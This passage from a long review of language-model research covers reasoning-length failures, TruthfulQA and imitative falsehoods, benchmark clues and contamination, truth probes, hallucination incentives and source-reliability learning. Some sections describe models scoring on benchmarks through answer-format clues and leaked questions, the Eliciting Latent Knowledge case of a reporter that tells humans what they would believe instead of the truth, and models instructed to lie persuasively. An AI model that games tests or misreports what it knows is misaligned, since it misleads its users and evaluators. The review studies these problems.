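| Counting, famous paradox | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek R1 |
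| Predicting grades, no examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini |
| Logic puzzles | None consistently | All nine |

On questions with irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% when there were five distractions and no set reasoning budget. One question mentioned a board game and a video game, gave a 13% chance that they were imported, and added that the total was probably even and no more than 38. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 answered two. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered that answer more than once but kept returning to the percentages, and finally multiplied 13 by 2 to get 26.

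OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini stayed close to perfect on the mathematics version, perhaps partly because they wrote less. They had more trouble with questions worded like well-known problems. One question described a room in which two people probably share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, but asked how many rooms there were. With a set reasoning budget, o3 did better when extra irrelevant sentences made the paradox harder to recognise.

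Without a set budget, an answer may be long because the model went wrong early and struggled to recover, in which case the error caused the length. A set budget avoids this problem, but few users would tell a model to use every token. Gema and colleagues also tried telling the models that they needn't use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse with longer reasoning when the question included irrelevant mathematics, though the two Claude 4 models declined less when predicting grades.

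### Predicting a student's grade

The grades task is the closest to a test of spurious correlation. Gema and colleagues took 500 students from a public dataset and gave the models each student's daily hours of study, sleep, exercise, social life and other activities, along with stress level and gender. The models had to predict a grade between 0 and 10. Study time was by far the best predictor of the true grades, with a correlation of 0.73.

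One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and reported 9.0 hours of physical activity. His grade was 7.3. Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In both written explanations, it acknowledged the long study hours but argued that so much exercise and so little sleep would leave the student exhausted.

The argument is plausible, but the figure for exercise may not be very informative. Opus 4's output included the observation that the student's hours added up to exactly 24. The hours in several other records from the dataset also total 24, so "physical activity" may be the time left over after the other activities. Across the whole test, as the reasoning budget grew, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours less closely, and sleep and stress more closely.

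Including 8 or 16 other students and their grades in the prompt largely solved the problem. All the models made smaller errors, and longer reasoning no longer increased their errors, except for o3-mini. The models could now look for a similar student and start from that student's grade.

However, the examples have to come from the same population as the test case. In another version, more study went with higher grades overall (a correlation of 0.63) but with lower grades inside each group of students (about −0.96). Gema and colleagues measured a root-mean-square error of 0.2 to 0.25 when the examples came from the test student's own group, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from another group. Increasing the reasoning from 100 to 20,000 tokens made little difference in either case. Nothing in the prompt showed how the two groups differed, so the model could not learn this by reasoning longer about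 the same examples.

### Model size and reasoning length cause different failures

Gema and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one task, the model has to use a new definition, such as π = 462, and in another it has to give a well-known phrase a different ending. Accuracy mostly stayed level or improved as the models reasoned for longer. The main exception was Sonnet 4 on the well-known phrases, where its accuracy dropped once it reasoned at all but didn't drop further with more reasoning.

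Longer reasoning can help here because the rule is in the prompt. A model that starts to use the familiar value of π can reread the prompt and find that π is redefined as 462. But in the grades task, the prompt without examples has no information that could show whether sleep matters more than study.

Longer reasoning also does not always lead to this decline. The same three models showed no marked decline on four collections of school arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant details, although they used fewer than 1,000 tokens on these. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to produce a decline, so their results show that it can happen, but not how often in ordinary use.

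### What later studies add

The models in that study date from 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of its tasks on models released in 2026. Later work on reasoning length mostly concerns other kinds of problem. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy as rising with length at first and then becoming unstable. It cites cases in which a model had the right answer but then switched to a longer, incorrect line of reasoning.

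The effect of longer reasoning seems to depend on how a model is trained. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that some model families did better with long reasoning on hard problems while others did better with short reasoning, and attributed the difference to training after pretraining. In audio language models, *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) removed the decline by rewarding the reasoning process. Accuracy then peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about chains of many thousands of tokens.

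*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably help models answer questions that depend on factual knowledge. This fits the surname experiment, in which a model had no record of a stranger's birthplace to recall.

Developers can also use extra computation to run several separate attempts and take a vote. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that this is not interchangeable with one longer chain, because the two methods fail in different ways. A vote can remove mistakes that differ between attempts, but if a shortcut leads most attempts to the same wrong answer, the vote will select that answer.

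### Faults inserted into the reasoning

Whether a chain of reasoning corrects an error depends partly on whether the model notices the bad step. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested this by giving 13 models partial solutions to school mathematics problems, each with a fault inserted, and asking the models to finish them. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of fault.

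They defined robustness as accuracy with the fault divided by accuracy with the correct steps. For each fault, they fitted a straight line whose slope is the gain in robustness for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

| Fault | Average loss of accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | 18.0 points | 0.194 |
| Changed units | 8.6 points | 0.065 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 points | 0.031 |
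| False claim credited to the problem's author | 2.8 points | 0.026 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 0.4 points | 0.006 |

Larger size helped most when models were given a wrong calculation. These errors reduced accuracy from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 96% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 99% to 96% for Qwen3 235B. GPT-4o-mini accepted the false step 42 + 14 = 54 and continued from 54. Gemini 3 Flash called a similar mistake in another problem a typo and recalculated.

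The slope for false claims is much lower, but small models already resisted them well. The fitted line starts at 0.916 for a model with one billion parameters, compared with 0.415 for wrong calculations. Robustness cannot exceed 1, so a line that starts at 0.916 and reaches 1 at a trillion parameters has a slope of only 0.028. The measured slope of 0.026 is close to that. This test left little room for improvement, so the low slope doesn't show that size gives little protection against misleading suggestions.

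The test was also easy, because Aravindan and Kejriwal left the correct equation just before the false claim. They also attributed the claim to the problem's author, although they call the fault "sycophancy", which usually means agreeing with the user. The claim still sometimes disrupted the reasoning indirectly. When told that the author thought 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B did not use the 4, but it reinterpreted the whole problem and answered 60 instead of 45.

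The slopes are rough. Aravindan and Kejriwal had to estimate the sizes of several models because the developers don't publish them, and they didn't separate the effect of size from that of training. Some of the unit results may not reflect errors, since many questions didn't specify the unit of the answer. The solutions were also only three to ten steps long, and their faults were easier to check than a spurious correlation. A model can recalculate 42 + 14 from the text, whereas one student's record isn't enough to work out whether sleep affects grades more than study does.

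## Do more capable models repeat common misconceptions?

A model can check 42 + 14 by redoing the sum, but it can't check a myth this way when most of its training text repeats it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether larger language models repeat more of these myths, and found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. Among newer models, this trend has mostly reversed, though researchers have only partly separated the causes.

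### Why better prediction can mean more falsehoods

Language models give false answers for at least two reasons. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for 1241 × 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. It had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better predictor should make fewer such mistakes. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. This is an imitative falsehood, one that people often write, so a better predictor should be more likely to repeat it.

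If 60% of the passages about broken mirrors mention bad luck, the model with the lowest loss gives the myth a probability of 60%. But if it always outputs its most probable answer, it will repeat the myth every time. A weaker model that has not learned to connect mirrors with luck may instead output a vague but true statement about glass.

By this argument, growth makes a model less truthful only until the model repeats the myth as often as its training text does. Further growth may even make it more truthful, because a better predictor can recognise contexts in which writers avoid myths, such as medical reference pages.

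### The TruthfulQA results

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a misconception, and judged the models' answers by hand. They counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" qualified. They recorded separately whether an answer was informative. The table shows the results for GPT-3 and for GPT-Neo/J, a similar family of open models trained on different text.

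| Model | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3B | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 125M | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 1.3B | 37.9% | 74.5% | 16.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 2.7B | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 6B | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |

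The decline in true answers comes entirely from a drop in true but uninformative answers, which made up about 23% of the smallest GPT-3's answers and 2% of the largest one's. Informative answers were true about a fifth of the time for both the smallest and largest models in each family. The larger models gave more false answers because they gave informative answers more often.

A multiple-choice version gives some separate evidence, because it compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed true and false answers. There too, the largest GPT-Neo/J model scored lower than the smallest, by 12%, although no model did significantly better than guessing.

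Lin and colleagues also tested whether strange wording caused the larger models' errors. They changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary question of the same form. For example, replacing "mirror" with "plate" in a question about breaking a mirror would remove the superstition. On these matched controls, larger models did better than smaller ones in every family. When the researchers paraphrased the original questions instead, the scores hardly changed, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones. Strange wording therefore probably doesn't explain the larger models' lower scores, though the researchers could not rule out weaknesses related to the questions' meaning.

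The choice of questions put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers selected 437 of the 817 questions by testing candidates on that model and discarding those it consistently got right. On the other 380, its average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.284, still below the smallest GPT-3's 0.378 but above the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 0.258.

The human baseline comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Of these answers, 94% were true and 87% were both true and informative.

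### Trends that reverse at larger sizes

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Multiple-choice scores had begun to rise with size among the largest models, but so slowly that, on a straight-line projection, OpenAI's InstructGPT would need 10^20 parameters to reach even 48%. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress than that.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find inverse scaling on any kind of task. The organizers gave third prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions. No task met the criteria for a second or grand prize.

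Imitation of human mistakes was the suspected cause for only one of the 11 winning tasks. That task tested modus tollens, the inference from "if P, then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". For example, if John has a dog whenever he has a pet, and he has no dog, then he has no pet. People often get this wrong, so larger models might have learned the mistake from them. Small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%, but the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a general tendency to say yes or no could produce either score. Two versions of GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly. The task is therefore weak evidence that models learn human fallacies as they get larger.

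McKenzie and colleagues attribute the other ten results to different causes. In some tasks, the model relied on what it had memorized instead of following its instructions. In others, the prompt contained misleading examples, or an easier task that resembled the real one. For example, in one question the model had to choose what a beagle is not, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A small model answers at random, while a larger one can identify a beagle as a dog but fails to account for the "not", so it chooses "dog".

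A still larger model might handle the "not" correctly, and its score would recover. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility with Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. With one worked example in the prompt, performance did not keep falling on any of the four. The recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest PaLM was still no better than the smallest.

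Misconceptions could follow the same course if a small model hasn't learned a myth, a medium-sized one has, and a large one has also learned that it is false. Wei and colleagues mention that earlier results on TruthfulQA had shown performance falling and then recovering as models grew. But they call their explanation speculative, and they did not test why any of the reversals occurred.

Some failures also persisted. On Memo Trap, the contest's task of giving well-known phrases new endings, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

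### Human feedback and newer models

Developers now train nearly all chatbots on human ratings or similar feedback, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from size. Early results suggest that later training mattered. Before such training, Anthropic's larger models scored lower than its smaller ones, as with GPT-3. This reversed after developers trained the models to answer as they would when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

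Training on human feedback didn't help on every task. In one contest task, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelt word. Larger models tended to correct the spelling. This tendency was stronger in some models trained on human feedback, even though their developers had trained them to follow instructions.

In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) retested the question with models from about 2024 and found that the most generally capable now tended to score highest. They think the strongest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably came close to human performance on a new version with two options per question, though they had no human score for that version. The original trend had also stopped holding for base models, so feedback training cannot fully explain the change. But base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability,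 and Evans and colleagues conclude that later training substantially improves truthfulness. They add that it is unclear how closely base models' scores follow size when the models write their own answers.

Myths that people rarely debunk in writing may last longer. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (January 2026) compared people's and language models' agreement with false statements about autism, and reports that the models endorsed more myths on average. The models did worse on claims about empathy and schooling, such as the claim that autistic people have no empathy, and better on widely debunked claims, such as the claim that screen use causes autism. This pattern would be expected if models learn corrections from the text that contains them. However, about a fifth of the human participants were close to someone with autism. The comparison also pools the models, so it provides no evidence about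 the effect of model size.

### Clues and leaked questions

A high TruthfulQA score is evidence of truthfulness only if a model needs to know the facts to get one. TurnTrout (2025) argued in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that this wasn't true of the original multiple-choice version, because simple rules could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question. One rule is that if only one option is correct, any option that implies another must be wrong. "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "Water can be turned into wine", so the first is wrong. Another rule is to choose the option that least resembles the others. In practice, a program using these rules got about two-thirds of the questions right.

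Evans and colleagues introduced their two-option version in response. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, and they take this as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because guessing gets 50% right with two options and about 20% with five or six, so a model could gain from the clues and still score lower on the original.

The new version also contains clues to which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of its true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, because the natural reply to a myth is "No". A simple classifier that used only six features of the wording, such as length and the number of negations, labelled 68.9% of answers correctly without seeing any questions. Of the 18 models on a public leaderboard in September 2026, 16 scored lower than that. The classifier's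 accuracy and the models' scores measure different things, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models use these clues, but it makes a score in that range hard to interpret.

The researchers then removed pairs of answers until the classifier was barely better than guessing, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. The ranking of 14 open models changed little (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the clues probably don't explain most of the differences between those models. The clues matter more when developers use the benchmark for training. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the original pairs, got 26.7% right on new questions where the clues pointed to the false answer. When trained on the cleaned pairs, it got 45.0%.

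A model's score can also depend on the format of its answers. In *TriEval* (2026), which used only 30 TruthfulQA questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored 0% because it wrote explanations when the scoring program expected a single letter.

Contamination, where test questions leak into training data, is another problem. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, and Evans and colleagues note that developers may target the test in later training. Nobody seems to have measured how much this has raised recent scores. For MMLU, another old and widely copied test, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of memorisation on an average of 72.5% of the sampled questions across six leading models.

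*Hubble* (2025) added test questions to training data to measure the effect. On one language test, the models did not generalize from the added questions to slightly altered versions of them. On another, their scores rose from almost 0% to over 50% even on questions that had not been added. A newly written set of myths would therefore be a better test than TruthfulQA, but models that had seen TruthfulQA in training might still have some advantage on it.

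### What is true and what sounds true

A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound will do well on ordinary facts but badly on myths and surprising truths. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) tested whether models stop doing this during pretraining. It used OLMo 3 and Apertus, two open model families whose developers publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive points in training.

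The prompts contained claims marked true or false. In these examples, truth and plausibility always agreed, as in "The Renaissance began in Japan", which is false and sounds false. The model could therefore label new claims by judging either truth or plausibility. In the test claims, the two disagreed. The test had 287 surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury, and 277 claims about common misconceptions, such as the belief that frogs are reptiles.

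The models switched back and forth between judging truth and judging plausibility, sometimes between neighbouring checkpoints, instead of improving steadily. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and they also found it in tests unrelated to truth. In one, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

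Such jumps could be noise, so the researchers ran several checks:

- On ten standard datasets, including word problems in mathematics and general knowledge, the same models' scores stayed stable.
- The reversals also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so they were not produced by tiny changes that happened to tip the model's choice.
- One more training step hardly changed the probabilities, even with a high learning rate.
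- Averaging the parameters of five successive checkpoints reduced the reversals but did not remove them.

Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow patterns compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determine which one the model uses. In a small follow-up on the sums test, they continued training one model on selected data and could keep it using either the general method or the shallow pattern. They did not repeat this for truth and plausibility.

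Larger models more often ignored the shallow pattern, while smaller ones were slow to stop relying on it or never stopped. But the larger models had the same reversals on harder tasks, and they had no advantage over smaller models that had used the same amount of computation. Checkpoints that did well on one dataset often did badly on another, although larger models' results were more consistent across datasets.

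In one comparison, a difference between checkpoints remained after further training, which developers usually do before releasing a model. The researchers gave two OLMo 3 checkpoints, saved after 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, the same further training in mathematics. The earlier checkpoint, which had done better on their tests, then scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

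OLMo 3 could probably still subtract but stopped using that ability on this prompt. Its scores on ordinary mathematics stayed level, so it is unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract and relearned it within 40 billion tokens. A model may likewise give a wrong answer about a myth even though it has learned the truth.

### Knowing and saying

Changing a model's instructions may reveal knowledge that its usual answers don't show. Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 one prompt that encouraged truthful answers and another that encouraged false ones. Its answers were true 58.1% of the time with the first prompt, 12.5% with the second, and 20.4% in the standard test. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% in the standard test to 21.4% with the truthful prompt. That prompt mostly made GPT-3's answers more cautious and revealed little additional knowledge.

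In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several leading recent models to persuade people for or against conspiracy theories, and allowed them to lie. The models substantially changed people's beliefs in both directions. They were far less effective at promoting conspiracies when told to use only accurate information, which suggests they could identify many of their false claims, though the instruction may also have made them more careful in general. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

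### Looking for truth inside a model

If a model represents truth internally, a probe might be able to detect it regardless of the model's output. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and recorded the models' internal activity. In the larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups, and a probe trained on one subject often worked on others. The researchers also shifted the activity from one group towards the other, which made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it suggests that the model uses the information.

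But probes can learn shortcuts too. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements failed when "not" was added to those statements.

Another approach uses no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), pair each statement with its negation and look for a feature that is on for one and off for the other, since exactly one of the two must be true. But other features can behave this way too. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text and found that the method often detected what Alice thought.

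Common misconceptions are a particularly hard case because, if the labels come from ordinary facts, "true" and "widely believed" match on nearly every training example, and a probe could learn either. Only statements on which the two differ can separate them, and whoever labels those statements must know the right answer when most people don't.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. A second program, the reporter, reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, hoping it will learn to translate the system's knowledge. But it could instead become a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

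Both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator reports a theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. More careful labellers would catch some of these cases, but the reporter could then learn to simulate those labellers. This thought experiment doesn't establish that training would produce a simulator, but it does mean that a probe's high accuracy on questions people can answer is weak evidence of its accuracy on questions they get wrong.

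### Tests that reward guessing

A model may also assert something false because it doesn't know the answer and has learned to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary tests encourage guessing, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that says it doesn't know has none. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will therefore tend to favour models that guess.

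They also explain why a base model would guess. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. They expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong when 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear just once, even if the text contains no errors.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

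p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right loses 2.6 points on average.

The usual practice of scoring models by accuracy alone can favor a model that gives far more wrong answers. OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 24% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer correctly, 22%, but only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half the questions.

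The argument about incentives is plausible, but this example doesn't test it, because the two models differ in more than how developers scored them. The remedy would also do little about misconceptions. A model that is 95% confident in a misconception will still assert it at a 75% confidence threshold.

Models from 2026 still invent the names of software packages when writing code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they named did not exist. In an earlier study, the best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59%. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package named but the lowest share of responses with an invented package, 2.15%, because it refused almost a third of the requests.

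## Can a model learn from its training data which sources to trust?

A learner that gives every document the same weight will adopt a myth that most writers repeat. It could do better by working out which sources tend to be right and giving their claims more weight.

Suppose a learner has checked 20 claims from each of two sources. Source A was right on 18 of them and source B on 10. The sources now disagree about a new yes-or-no claim, and the learner has no other reason to favour either answer. Let a and b be the probabilities that each source is right. If the sources make their mistakes independently, Bayes' theorem gives the odds in favour of A's answer as

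[a/(1 − a)] × [(1 − b)/b].

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the odds are nine to one, so A's answer has a probability of 0.9. B's answer makes no difference, because a source that is right half the time on yes-or-no claims is no more informative than a coin toss. If B had been right on 15 of its 20 claims, the probability of A's answer would fall to 0.75. If B had been right on only four, its disagreement would raise the probability of A's answer to 0.97.

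Twenty claims are a small sample, so a careful learner would be slightly less sure. If it initially considered every level of reliability equally likely, it would estimate A's reliability at 19/22, or about 0.86.

The learner can calculate a source's reliability only from claims it can check, and it can check them only against its other evidence. The calculation therefore measures how often the source agrees with that evidence. In the case of the composer's miscopied birth year, another website that copies the error will look reliable, and a historian who consulted the parish register will look mistaken. A good record on checkable claims may also be weak evidence of reliability on other kinds of claim. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) examines this by giving fictional informants identical records and comparing how much language models rely on those records when judging natural and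 spiritual explanations of the same event.

Language models are usually pretrained on text that doesn't come with its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) says that models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style, and that they rarely see two documents on the same subject together. Even stating a source's reliability doesn't guarantee that a model will use that information properly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted towards the answers of a source that the prompt described as 0% accurate. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that models differ widely in how they respond to stated accuracy figures.

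### An experiment with random tags

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model can learn how reliable a source is during ordinary training. In implicit meta-learning, ordinary training changes how much a model later learns from different kinds of text. It is called "implicit" because nobody designed the training procedure to have this effect.

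They took facts about 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each person, on topics such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. They then replaced the names with meaningless aliases. For example, if Cleopatra's alias was "xyz", the question became "What did xyz do?" and the answer was "Queen". Separate documents contained definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a name. The tags were random six-character strings, so the model could not have learned anything about them in pretraining.

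The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and definitions. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers about that alias. Definitions with the other tag never did. One of these might say that "abc" was Socrates, for instance, while the answers about "abc" placed him in the United Kingdom.
2. They trained the same model on definitions of new aliases, with equal numbers carrying each tag and no questions.
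3. They asked the model about the new aliases and counted how often its answers fitted the person named in the definition.

The model did better on new aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The second step had no questions, so it did not reward this difference. The loss on the definitions was nearly the same for both tags, so the model had learned to predict both kinds about equally well but used the reliably tagged ones more when answering. The effect was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with different random tags and aliases.

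#### Comparison with no definition and with an unknown tag

As a baseline, the researchers included aliases that had questions but no definition. After the first step, the model did better than this baseline on aliases with reliable definitions and slightly worse on those with unreliable ones, so it had learned something even from definitions that the answers always contradicted. It also got some answers right on aliases it had never seen, because questions such as the one about gender have few possible answers.

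Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested a third tag, which first appeared in the second training step. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider than on the ordinary questions, but the model did even better on definitions with the third tag. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag without learning any special trust in the reliable one, though that wouldn't explain why the reliable tag did worse than an unfamiliar one. The researchers say they are unsure how to explain this. When they combined the two training steps into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the third.

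#### When a reliable source is wrong

In another version, each tag marked a mix of true and false definitions. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the model ignored the tags and absorbed the definitions that agreed with the answers. When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true, and 5% of those with the unreliable tag, the model relied more on the tags than on the answers. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though its training data included answers that contradicted the false ones.

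This resembles the cow classifier, whose background rule was also right 95% of the time. A source's reputation is useful evidence, but a model that relies on it too heavily will accept a reputable source's mistakes and reject correct claims from less reputable ones.

#### The effect of size

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The researchers expected this, because a model can detect that defining "abc" as Socrates is wrong only if it has learned that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. Larger models have learned more such facts, so the trend may result from this extra factual knowledge rather than a better general ability to identify reliable sources.

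A much smaller network, trained from scratch on puzzles about lists of numbers, showed a weak version of the effect. An image network trained on handwritten digits did much better with definitions that carried the reliable tag, as long as its training data covered enough aliases. The effect therefore doesn't require pretraining or a billion parameters.

The effect also depended on the order of words in the definitions. It disappeared on direct questions about an alias when the definition gave the person's name before the alias. This fits an earlier finding, known as the reversal curse, that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". All of these experiments used toy data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that testing on real training text is an important next step.

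#### Possible mechanisms

One explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to change its loss fastest. Suppose the gradient for a definition is g and the gradient for a related question is h. A small training step of size ε on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

−ε (g · h).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, g · h is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer to the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that after the first step of training, the gradients align more often for definitions with the reliable tag.

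The researchers compared gradients on definitions and questions that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, but another measure, the distance between the gradients, did not show this. Theory also suggests that training on small batches of examples tends to align gradients. As expected, the effect weakened with larger batches and almost vanished when a batch contained nearly all the data. But overall accuracy also fell, so the batch-size result could have another cause.

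Another possible explanation is that the model stores the two kinds of definition in different parts of its parameters and learns to retrieve only one kind. A probe run while the model was answering a question found no sign of which tag the alias's definition had carried. The model therefore probably doesn't retrieve the tag to determine whether to use the definition, but it could still have learned to retrieve information from only one place. Both explanations could be true, since this one is about how the model stores the definitions and the other is about why training produces the effect.

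### Junk text and domain names

Web pages aren't labeled as reliable or unreliable, but their addresses show where they came from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied whether labeling text with its source helps a model learn from mixed data. They trained models on invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to recall the facts as accurately as it did. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one when each appeared 100 times.

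Junk text greatly reduced how much useful knowledge models stored. When the training data had seven tokens of junk for every useful token, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much as they did without junk. A model with 100 million parameters would store about 5 million bits instead of 100 million. More repetition helped, but models that saw each fact 1,000 times alongside junk still stored about 23% less than models that saw each fact 100 times without it.

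Allen-Zhu and Li then put the same special token at the start of every useful document. The reduction shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, although they had not told the model what the token meant. They compare this to starting every Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org" and conclude that a model can identify knowledge-rich domains on its own.

However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a document in this experiment counted as useful rather than junk if its subject came up often, whether or not it agreed with other documents. The model learned which text was worth memorising, not which text was true, so a frequently repeated myth would count as useful.

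### Web addresses before documents

Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested the idea on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. For the first 90% of training, they put one piece of metadata, the website's domain name, before each document, and for the rest they left it out. The model averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained without domain names scored 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding the domain names reduced the data needed by a third.

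Models with between 600 million and 8 billion parameters all improved. The gains seemed larger above a billion parameters, but the trend was noisy and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. This held only when the test prompts contained five solved examples; without examples, the models' final scores were almost the same (46.9% and 46.7%). The study did not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' method, perhaps because it used different data, models and testing software.

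#### Do quality scores help?

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tested whether a model benefits from knowing a document's quality as well as its source. Giving the model web addresses helped, but adding scores from a program trained to rate how educational a page is cancelled that advantage.

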